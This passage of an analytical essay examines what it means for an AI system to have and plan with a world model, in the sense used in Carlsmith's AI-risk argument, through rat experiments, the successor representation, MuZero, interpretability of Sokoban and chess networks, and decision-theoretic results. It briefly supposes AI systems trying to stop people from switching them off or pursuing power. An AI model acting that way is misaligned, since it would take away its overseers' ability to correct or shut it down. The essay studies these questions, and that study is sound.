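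They propose that the brain has both controllers and, for each action, relies on the one that is more certain of its estimate. Tree search makes good use of limited experience because one new fact about a link affects the value of every action that leads to it, but it accumulates errors with each step of the search. Caching needs a lot of experience, then gives its answer without further calculation. So tree search should dominate early in training, in tasks that spread experience over several actions, and close to the reward. Caching should take over after long practice of a simple task, especially for actions further from the reward.

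Daw and colleagues reproduced this pattern in simulations, but they did not try to match the rats' exact response rates, and they built the theory on the same results it explains. They also treated the two controllers as strictly separate, though they acknowledged that the brain areas involved are intertwined. Lesion studies give the account some independent support. Damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, kept overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation, and damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex made moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

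Researchers have since run versions in which money loses its value. In one, reported in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, 95 people made choices that led to gold or silver coins. After 200 trials they learned that one type of coin had become worthless, then made ten more choices without feedback, so they couldn't relearn from the results. People who had relied more on model-based learning earlier in the task were less likely to keep choosing the worthless coins.

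### Predictions that survive a change of rewards but not a change of routes

Devaluation can show that an animal has stored outcomes as well as values, but not how it has stored them. It might have a transition function and chain the steps together each time it chooses, or it might have done the chaining in advance and stored only where each action eventually leads.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a representation of the latter sort, called the *successor representation*. His interest was in generalisation. He argued that a learner should treat two states as similar to the extent that similar states follow them, and he showed that an ordinary model-free learning method could acquire a representation with this property. For a system that follows a fixed policy π, the successor representation is a table with an entry for every pair of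 states:

M(s, s′) = the expected number of future visits to s′, starting from s and following π

Later visits count for less, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step. The value of a state is then the sum, over all states, of the expected visits multiplied by the reward there:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

For example, the student can take the number 4 bus from home via the station to the restaurant, or the number 9 via the bridge to the leaflet office. For simplicity, we set γ to 1 and count the visits that follow each choice of bus.

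| Choice at home | Station | Bridge | Restaurant | Leaflet office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Number 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a reward of 10 at the restaurant and 10 at the leaflet office, each bus is worth 10. When the currency collapses, the reward at the leaflet office becomes 0. She multiplies again and finds that the number 4 bus is worth 10 and the number 9 is worth 0. She changes her choice at once, as she would with a transition function.

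Suppose instead that the bus company swaps the second halves of the two routes, so buses now run from the station to the leaflet office and from the bridge to the restaurant. She learns this on a day when friends drop her at the station and later at the bridge, and she rides on from there. If she has a transition function, she replaces two links, chains the steps again from home, and takes the number 9 to her meal. If she has the successor representation, she corrects the rows for the station and the bridge, but the rows for her choices at home change only when she makes the whole journey from home. Those rows still have the number 4 ending at the restaurant, so she takes it and ends up at the leaflet office with a worthless £10.

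*Reward Bases* derives the successor representation as the sum M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, where T here is the table of transition probabilities under the current policy and I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting state itself. Each higher power of T covers one step further ahead. A system that stores only M has no separate entry for "from the station, the bus goes to the restaurant" that it could correct and then reuse everywhere. However, M equals the inverse of I − γT, so someone who had all of M could calculate T from it. Unlike action values, the successor representation therefore contains the information about single steps, but not in a form that its method of choosing actions uses.

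M can also adjust to changed rewards only to a limited extent, because it depends on the policy. The student could always have walked from the station to the market, but she never did because there was nothing for her there. If a stall now offers her a Saturday job worth 30, the best plan is to take the number 4 and walk to the market. Her table has 0 expected visits to the market after she takes the number 4, so the new reward adds 30 × 0 to that option's value. Her choice at home reflects a changed reward only if her old way of travelling is still the best one.

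| What the system stores | Outcomes change in worth | Routes change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Needs new experience | Needs new experience |
| Action values | Needs new experience | Needs new experience |
| Successor representation | Adjusts at once, if the old policy is still the right one | Needs new experience |
| Transition function and rewards | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |

Adams and Dickinson changed the value of an outcome for their rats, so a rat with a successor representation would have passed their test. The experiment is good evidence that moderately trained rats don't rely only on a policy or action values, but it can't show whether the rats had a transition function.

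### People and changed routes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, looked for the difference in people. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 short games. In each game they learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the middle and final images of each sequence, with either the rewards swapped or the links between the middle and final images swapped. Either change reversed which starting image was better. At the end, the participants rated their preference between the two starting images, which they had not seen since the change.

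Someone who uses action values should miss both changes, and someone who uses a transition function should handle both equally well. Someone who uses only a successor representation should succeed when the rewards swap and fail completely when the links swap. The participants fell between the last two cases. They changed their preferences most when the rewards had swapped, considerably when the links had swapped, and hardly at all in control games where nothing changed. They took longest to answer after the links had swapped. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine the successor representation with some step-by-step planning, and a model that mixed the two matched the ratings better than either did alone.

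Participants in that experiment only watched, so it provides little evidence about *actions* and outcomes. In the second experiment, participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle, and 88 of the 115 recruits learned the task well enough for the analysis. Again, more of them switched to the better first choice after the rewards changed than after the open routes changed.

A less interesting explanation is that people plan with a transition function but learn about links more slowly than about rewards. To test this, Momennejad and colleagues added a condition like the market stall, where participants learned only about a change in reward, which altered the best route from a middle room. A planner who was merely slow to learn about links should have done well. The participants did about as badly as when the routes had changed, which favours the successor representation. This may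 not settle the matter, since researchers are still comparing the two explanations. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), for example, simulates a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions alongside versions of the successor representation.

Momennejad and colleagues describe the successor representation as itself "a sort of world model" because it predicts future events, at least in total. Carlsmith's wording seems to fit this, since his part (a) covers causal relationships between outcomes and "actions/outputs/policies", and the successor representation links a policy to its outcomes. If the table has a row for each first action, as the student's does, a system can also use it to compare actions, but only by what happens if it takes each action now and behaves as usual afterwards. Under the action-outcome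 reading, such a system has a model even if it predicts the results of its usual behavior well but can predict very little about a plan that departs from that behavior in several places.

### A lookup table is enough

This reading does not require any understanding of why an action has its outcome. A vending machine may store a list in which turning coil 14 drops crisps and coil 15 drops chocolate. The list represents which outcomes follow from which actions, and it can be wrong if someone loads the machine carelessly. When a customer chooses chocolate on the screen, the machine finds the coil listed as dropping chocolate and turns it. On a literal interpretation, the machine does both (a) and (b).

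Requiring a system to learn its model would exclude AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which Carlsmith counts as planners. So would requiring a large model, since a Go board is a tiny part of the world. He could say that what the vending machine does isn't close enough to planning a trip. That is surely right, but the action-outcome reading alone doesn't explain why.

A table is impractical in complex settings because it needs a row for every combination of state and action, and the number of states doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact about the situation. With 20 such facts and 10 actions, the table has about 10 million rows, which a computer can store easily. With 100 facts and the same 10 actions, it has more than 10³¹. In a setting as varied as a business or a laboratory, a system would have to work out most effects of its actions from something more compact, such as general rules about how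 things behave. It could then also make some predictions about situations it had never encountered.

So lookup tables may be a problem only in small worlds. That will reassure anyone concerned about systems with strategic awareness, since no table of past experience has a row for what would happen if the system tried to stop people from turning it off. But the need to cover such situations comes from strategic awareness, and the definition of agentic planning has to work without that property. If "models of the world" in that definition means only a mapping from actions to outcomes, the vending machine has a model of the world.

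### A mapping can be idle

This reading is about what a system stores, but a system can store a mapping that has no effect on what it does. Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who has moved house and knows which turning leads to the new address, but takes the turning to the old one while talking to a friend on the way home. This person's model of the streets is better than most lookup tables, but it did not influence that choice.

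The overtrained rats may be similar. Daw and colleagues report that damage to the infralimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, restores sensitivity to devaluation in rats that had already formed a habit. They cite Coutureau and Killcross (2003), who got the same effect by inactivating this area. If the knowledge that the lever gives food had faded with practice, it is hard to see how switching off part of the cortex could bring it back. More probably the rats kept that knowledge while habit controlled their behavior.

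On the action-outcome reading, the habitual rat has a world model and the absent-minded walker has one too. Carlsmith clearly wants more than this, since his planners have to use their models. The obvious repair is to add that the mapping must influence choice. Devaluation is then a convenient test, because a change in the worth of an outcome can affect behaviour before any new experience only if something links the action to the outcome. (Whether behaviour alone could reveal the whole mapping is a harder matter.)

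But "influence" can be indirect. In a family of reinforcement learning methods called Dyna, a system uses its model to generate simulated experience and learns from that experience as if it were real. Suppose the student spends Friday evening imagining the next day's journeys and outcomes and adjusts her stored action values accordingly, then on Saturday morning picks the job with the higher value. She would choose correctly if the currency collapsed on Friday afternoon, but if it collapsed at breakfast on Saturday, she would still go out with the leaflets. She acts on the basis of a model in the sense that her model determined her stored values, but she doesn't consider the outcomes of her actions when she chooses. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that people may do something like this with the successor representation, updating it by replaying experiences while they rest.

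Unlike the student, MuZero uses its learned model while it is choosing a move. Whether this matters depends on how much can change between rehearsal and action. A system that rehearses every night would behave almost exactly like one that plans on the spot if each day were much the same, but in an unfamiliar situation it would have to rely on the numbers it computed the night before.

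## Reading three: predictive states that a planner can query

The query reading excludes idle models, such as the absent-minded walker's knowledge of the way to her new address, by requiring that the system use its model. On this reading, a system has a model of the world if three things are true of it:

- It has internal states that predict something about its environment.
- The predictions cover actions it has not taken, including some that it goes on to reject.
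- Its choice depends on the predictions, so that different ones could have led it to act differently.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik described something very similar in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out several actions in the model, pick the best one, and prepare for situations before they arose.

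Craik also discussed Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine that only predicts. Its pulleys and levers produce a combined movement that rises and falls as the water does at a particular port. The machine does not affect the tide or use its own output. A harbour master who reads the output before deciding whether a ship should leave at noon or at six does the planning that the machine lacks. Together, the machine and the harbour master satisfy the query reading, which fits Carlsmith's view that a planner may consist of several interacting systems.

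AI researchers usually define a world model without mentioning the system that uses it. *World Models*, a 2026 survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, reports that people who work on model-based reinforcement learning often use the term for a learned transition function and a prediction of reward. Others use it for a general simulator that can support reasoning about what would happen in different circumstances. A system could contain either kind of model and never consult it.

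### A state made of predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh gave the idea of a predictive state an exact form in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). They define a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of those observations if the system takes those actions, given everything that has happened so far:

p(o₁ … oₖ | h, a₁ … aₖ)

where h is the history, the a's are actions and the o's are observations. A predictive state is a set of these predictions from which the system can calculate the prediction for any other test.

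Suppose a woman finds a torch in a drawer, and there is an even chance that its batteries are flat. If they are good, the torch lights nine times out of ten when she presses the button, and fails the other time because the contact is loose. If they are flat, it never lights. She can also fit new batteries, which are always good.

| What has happened so far | Press: it lights | Press twice: it lights both times | Fit new batteries, then press: it lights |
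|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.9 |
| One press, no light | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.9 |
| One press, light | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

She only has to remember the probability that the torch will light on the next press. The probability for two presses is always 0.9 times as large, and the one for new batteries never changes. She can also update the number she remembers. If it is p and the torch fails to light, the new number is the probability of a failure followed by a light, divided by the probability of a failure:

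new p = 0.1p / (1 − p)

Starting from 0.45, this gives 0.045 / 0.55, or about 0.082. The calculation uses only what she could do and what she would see, not the condition of the batteries. Littman and colleagues proved that if an environment has n hidden conditions, a predictive state never needs more than n tests.

The last column gives a prediction about something she has not done. The successor representation also consists of predictions, but they are for a system that keeps behaving as usual, whereas a test specifies the actions the system takes.

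The table alone does not make choices. If fetching new batteries is a nuisance, the woman might press once and fetch them only when her chance of a light on the next press drops to 0.082. She then satisfies the query reading because her choice depends on the predictions. She would not satisfy it if she put new batteries in every torch she found, even if she could recite the table.

The vending machine with its list of coils can also satisfy this reading, because its choice depends on the outcomes listed for coils it does not turn. If it also counts its stock and lists "nothing" as the outcome for an empty coil, its predictions change with its history, as the woman's do. This reading distinguishes using a model from merely having one, but it sets no minimum size for the world in the model. AlphaGo is a reason not to add one, because its world is only a Go board.

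### Predictions that no planner consults

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent for a car-racing game from three parts. The first compresses each video frame into 32 numbers. The second, a recurrent neural network (a network that carries a memory from one step to the next), predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its memory. Ha and Schmidhuber trained both parts on 10,000 runs of random driving, without giving them the score. The third part is a controller that steers, accelerates and brakes. It computes each of these three controls as a weighted sum of 288 numbers (the 32 for the frame and 256 from the network's memory) plus a constant, so it has 867 parameters.

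A controller that read only the compressed frame averaged 632 points over 100 trials, wobbled, and missed sharp corners. Adding a layer of computation raised the average to 788. Without the extra layer, letting the controller also read the predictive state in the recurrent network's memory raised it to 906, above the 900 at which the game counts as solved.

The recurrent network could predict what the next frame would look like if the car braked, because the action is one of its inputs. But during a race it receives only the action that the controller has already chosen. The controller reacts to the network's state, which carries information about what is coming. Ha and Schmidhuber write that the agent can "query the RNN instinctively" without rolling out hypothetical futures. They use "query" to mean accessing the network's state, but under the reading considered here a query has to specify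 an action, so their agent does not satisfy this reading while it drives.

Another experiment trained a controller for a shooting game inside a version of the game that the recurrent network generated. Here the network supplied the results of the controller's actions, but only during training.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied a case with no actions in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from simple random processes with a few hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates this set of probabilities, called a *belief state*, after every symbol. In one process, which had three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear function of the network's activations reproduced this fractal.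 In another process, the activations distinguished belief states that gave the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones, though the network was trained only to predict the next symbol.

These are predictive states in almost the full sense that Littman and colleagues gave the term, except that they don't include actions. The transformer's outputs don't affect the process, so a planner has no actions to ask about or choose between. On the query reading, the transformers are therefore only predictors.

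### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero does consult its model about moves it has not made. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how it works. For each move:

1. A *representation function* turns recent observations, such as the Go board or the Atari screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
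2. A *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state.
3. A *prediction function* takes any hidden state and returns a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of how well things will go from there (the value).
4. A search procedure that the designers wrote follows promising sequences of moves from the present hidden state. When it reaches a move it has not tried, it runs the dynamics and prediction functions and passes the resulting value back along the sequence. It does this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games.
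5. MuZero picks a real move, with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it. It then observes the result and starts again.

DeepMind trains the model on records of MuZero's own play. The procedure runs the model five steps forward along the moves MuZero made and adjusts it to predict the reward that followed, the value, and the policy that the search recommended. The hidden state does not have to resemble the board or contain enough information to redraw it.

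MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, though DeepMind had given AlphaZero the rules. In Go, searching with MuZero's learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even at 10 seconds per move, when training had used about 0.1 seconds. In Atari games, the gains from search were smaller and levelled off at about 100 simulations. MuZero also played Atari games well with a single simulation, which means following its learned policy without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. So even in MuZero, much of the choice of action can come from the learned policy rather than from search, and how much depends on the game.

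### A model that only has to get the value right

Researchers call a model like MuZero's *value equivalent*. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues gave the term a precise definition in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Take a function v that gives a worth to every state. A model with transition function T and reward r puts the worth of taking action a in state s at

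r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

where γ is again the discount for each step. A policy's result in s is the average of this over the actions the policy would take there. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they always give the same results.

The student's buses show how loose this can be. The number 4 goes to the restaurant, but suppose a false model has it going to the leaflet office, and v gives both places a value of 10. Both models then give the number 4 a value of 10, so they are equivalent. Now add a second function that gives the restaurant 10 and the leaflet office 0, as after the currency collapse. With this function, the true model still gives the number 4 a value of 10, but the false one gives it 0, so they are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues proved that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models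 qualify, until only the true one is left.

MuZero is a difficult case for the action-outcome reading. If a model must represent outcomes separately from how good they are, MuZero may not have one, because it is trained only to predict reward, value and policy. Its hidden states must contain more than values, since they have to support further predictions after any moves the search adds. But they are not guaranteed to be useful for a different objective. If someone reversed the scoring of a game, the rules built into AlphaZero would still be right, while MuZero's dynamics function might lack information needed under the new scoring.

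Carlsmith readily counts MuZero as a planner, and the query reading explains why. MuZero uses its hidden states to make predictions about hypothetical moves, and its choice of move depends on those predictions. If the two readings conflict here, I think we should drop the requirement for separate outcomes, at least as a condition for being a planner. A model whose predictions are good only for the system's present objective can still guide the pursuit of that objective.

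*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's learned model did poorly at evaluating policies unlike those that had produced its training data, so it could improve on the existing policy only to a limited extent. This is to be expected, because the model was trained on the moves that MuZero actually made. The paper suggests that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies. The learned policy also steers the search towards familiar moves, where the model is more reliable.

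Training such a model to predict observations too does not seem to change much. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an experiment that did this with MuZero. The model became slightly more accurate, but MuZero behaved in much the same way.

A planner can get an answer for any hypothetical move, but the answers get worse as the strategy becomes less familiar. A system can therefore satisfy this reading for ordinary choices and only barely for unusual ones.

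### Can a network plan without a built-in planner?

MuZero's designers wrote its search procedure, so the part that queries the model is easy to identify. Systems trained with model-free methods usually have no search procedure written by their designers. But the term "model-free" describes only the training, so it leaves open how these systems choose actions.

The best-studied example is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the network with model-free reinforcement learning in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

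Guez and colleagues looked for three behavioural signs of planning: handling new situations, learning from little data, and making use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels, while a system with a built-in procedure for simulating the future solved 84%. The network had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by 3.5% on levels with seven. When they made it stand still for up to 10 steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a retrained network learned to use extra time within its first 70 million training steps.

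A network that does better with more time probably uses that time to compute something useful, but these results can't show that it is predicting the effects of possible moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. These criteria are very close to the three conditions of the query reading.

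Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the grid and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw picture of the level. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the agent was forced to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

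Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short walk or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push the last box along a short route or a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. They altered the activations to put the probes' signal for "never" along the short route and a signal for the correct direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they made changes of the same size using probes with random settings. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

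| Layer altered | Long walk, trained probes | Long walk, random probes | Long push, trained probes | Long push, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than the random alterations at every layer, although the random alterations varied a lot from one set to the next. This is good evidence that the agent's choices depend on the routes it represents. The evidence that it evaluates routes and drops bad ones is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the probes showed an obvious route, then a different one after the obvious route turned out to be blocked.

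*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of what was missing by working out part of the mechanism. In the network it studied, groups of activations called path channels are high on a square when a box there will move in a particular direction. The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. To do this, they have to encode which square a push in a given direction leads to. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model.

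Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route that runs into a wall and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. When two routes are equally good, both are active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. In one such level, Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active. The network had therefore represented a route it would normally have rejected, which is the hardest part of the query reading to demonstrate.

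Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Most of the analysis concerns one network, though the main components also appeared in four others trained separately.

In this network, the same connections extend routes and prune them, so there is no separate model for a separate planner to consult. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the path channels also behave somewhat like action values. I don't think this disqualifies the network, because Carlsmith requires no particular algorithm, and the query reading is about what depends on what, which doesn't require the parts to be in different places. A network with no built-in planner can satisfy that reading, and this one very probably does.

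Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case. The whole level is visible, each move affects only nearby squares, and the network's layout matches the grid. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is less convenient, because a piece can affect squares on the far side of the board and the opponent replies. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search like MuZero's. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so that it picks a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not.

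The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced those for one square with activations from a slightly altered position and measured how far this reduced the odds of the winning move. The square where the player's next piece would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than it should have if the network were only reacting to the present position. On average, replacing its activations would reduce a 50% probability for the winning move to about 13%. Doing the same to the most sensitive of the ordinary squares would reduce it only to about 37%.

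A simple probe could also read off the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. So the network's states contain predictions of later moves, and its output depends on them. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult positions and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, so it might only work out the consequences of a move it already favours. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network processes several possible sequences of moves and looks up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a great deal with the position.

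A later result complicates the idea that the choice depends on the predictions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if its later layers did nothing. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the right move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by the same rules.

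The look-ahead was working normally in the failed puzzles, and the network's value estimate favoured the position after the right move in 97% of them. The last layers seem to contain a preference for safe, quiet moves, while the winning move was usually a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

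This resembles the rat that knows what the lever gives but presses it out of habit. The prediction still influenced the output. In one puzzle, cutting the connection that carries information back from the future move lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. But the prediction did not decide the output, and a system that chooses this way satisfies the query reading more fully in some positions than in others. The complete program, with its search, finds the right move in these puzzles given enough time. Whether "Leela" has a world model it plans with therefore depends partly on whether the name refers to the network or to the whole program.

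### What this implies for AlphaStar

Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar is an agentic planner. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the system in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They trained a network to imitate human games and then improved it by reinforcement learning against other versions of itself. The network outputs its next action directly, without searching through possible futures.

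On the tracking reading, AlphaStar clearly has a world model, since its states carry information about the game. On the query reading, its lack of a built-in search doesn't rule one out, because the Sokoban network has no built-in search either. Its strong play doesn't establish one, because StarCraft rewards good openings and well-drilled responses. During training, AlphaStar also received summaries of strategies from human games, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings, so some of its apparent foresight may be copied from human players.

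Look-ahead is also much harder to learn in StarCraft than in Sokoban, since the player can't see most of what the opponent is doing and a decision's effects may take many minutes to appear. But AlphaStar's network has a memory that persists through the game, so it could carry a plan from one action to the next.

I would not yet count AlphaStar as a planner on this reading, but experiments like those Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues ran in Sokoban could show that it is one. Researchers would have to find states in the network that predict the results of an attack or an expansion, including ones that AlphaStar considers but does not carry out, then change those states and see whether its choices change too.

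## Judging by behaviour: the "close enough" standard

The tracking, action-outcome and query readings all concern what a system has inside it. Carlsmith's own standard concerns prediction. A system counts as a planner if it is close enough to modelling the results of its actions, and using that model to choose among them, "to justify similar predictions".

He takes this standard from the human case, where he thinks it is enough that we can predict one another, at least sometimes, with (a) and (b) in mind. He then writes as though planners actually use models of the world. He says that if a system only behaves as though it used one, the difference by assumption doesn't matter for prediction. He applies the same rule to strategic awareness.

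Daniel Dennett had defended a similar view about minds in general. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he says we can predict what a thing will do from its physics or from what its designer built it to do. We can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. He calls this last method the intentional stance, and he holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably, in a wide range of cases, really does have beliefs. He notes that we could say a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the way to do so, but this would tell us nothing new about the lectern.

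Carlsmith claims less than Dennett, because he can leave open whether a planner "really" believes anything. But both have to say how much successful prediction is enough. We can usually predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20°C, believes the room is colder than that, and so turns on the heater. Carlsmith says thermostats are not planners, and the natural explanation is that these predictions fail in unusual circumstances. If an electrician mistakenly connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, it will keep turning on the air conditioner whenever the room is cold. A planner that learned of the mistake would stop, but a thermostat cannot learn of it. "Similar predictions" must therefore include predictions about what the system would do if circumstances changed.

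### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect behaviour does not show intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Their machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. For an hour it converses as well as a person, but Block concludes that the only intelligence it shows is that of its programmers.

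A similar machine could act by looking up each action in a table. Suppose it receives one of 10 possible observations at each of 50 steps, and a team of clever people has written down what a good planner would do after every possible history. The table needs about 10⁵⁰ rows, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Nobody could build it, but the example shows that a system could in principle behave like a planner without the process that normally produces that behaviour.

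On the query reading, this machine has no world model, because it never consults a prediction about an action it might take. Under the "close enough" standard, it is a planner for 50 steps, because it does everything we would predict of a planner. Calling a table a planner is odd, but it seems harmless for Carlsmith's purposes, because if the people who wrote the table had wanted the machine to gain power, anyone trying to stop it would do well to treat it as a planner.

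Smaller tables are a more practical worry. A table that covered only the situations people had tested would produce the same test results as a planner, then do something arbitrary in the first situation without a row. So the standard has to cover what a system would do in untested situations, although the evidence comes only from its past behaviour.

### Beliefs for a coin-tosser

Decision theorists have a more formal way to work out beliefs from behaviour. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among actions obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and took the action with the highest expected utility. Such results are called representation theorems.

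Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that such a theorem does not show what, if anything, a system has learned about its real environment. They add that we may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions at random.

For example, a machine at a bus stop might toss a coin to choose between the bus and a taxi. We can say that it wants to be on time and believes that each option gives it a 70% chance. Given that belief, the two options are equally good, so tossing a coin is rational. A belief that each gives it a 30% chance would fit its behaviour just as well, and both beliefs fit whatever the real odds are.

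This helps to explain why Carlsmith excludes robots that twitch at random. The beliefs we invented don't *justify* any predictions, because they let us predict nothing beyond the coin-tossing we started with. The example also shows that finding beliefs and objectives that fit a record of behaviour means little, since we can nearly always find a pair that fits if we may choose both. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the goals in advance and measuring success in the real environment.

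### What a competent agent has to know

Their theorem says, roughly, that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals has a policy from which an accurate transition function can be calculated. They assume the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can see which state it is in.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
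- The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The same goal and history always produce the same action.

The third assumption rules out permanent mistakes. A world in which someone might switch the agent off for good does not satisfy it.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and the number of simple goals in the sequence is its *depth*, n. They also join sequences with "or", so that the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

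The agent need not be perfect. Its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The condition has to hold for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset. The condition places no requirements on how the agent works or was trained.

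Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition function with a limit on its error, a strict version of the action-outcome reading. They contrast this definition with Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, under which even a constant action could count as a model.

### How an either-or goal gives away a probability

Suppose a robot can flip pancakes, and a flipped pancake lands back in the pan with probability p. We want to find out p by looking only at the robot's choices. We give it this goal, where k is a number that we pick:

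- press the red button, then flip 25 pancakes, of which at most k land in the pan; *or*
- press the blue button, then flip 25 pancakes, of which more than k land in the pan.

The robot has to use the same flip every time, so it can't affect how many land. It can only press the button for the more likely outcome. The goal has a depth of 51, with one step for the button and two for each pancake (the flip and its result).

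If p is 0.8, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k land (red) | More than k land (blue) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.22 | 0.78 | Blue |
| 19 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Red |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Red |

We raise k from 0 and note where the robot changes from blue to red. A perfect robot changes at k = 20, and 20 out of 25 is 0.8, which is p. In general, it changes at the median number of successes, which is always close to 25p. We only need to see the robot's first action, not any pancakes. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

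A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may press the wrong button, but only when the worse option is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. No row in the table meets that condition, so this robot would also switch at 20. When the two chances of success are closer, the robot may switch at a different point, which would change the estimate.

### How accurate the model has to be

The theorem limits the error in the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P:

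|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bottom of the fraction is 50 × 0.9 = 45. For a transition that happens half the time, the top is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the square root of 0.5/45 is about 0.105.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 6.7 |

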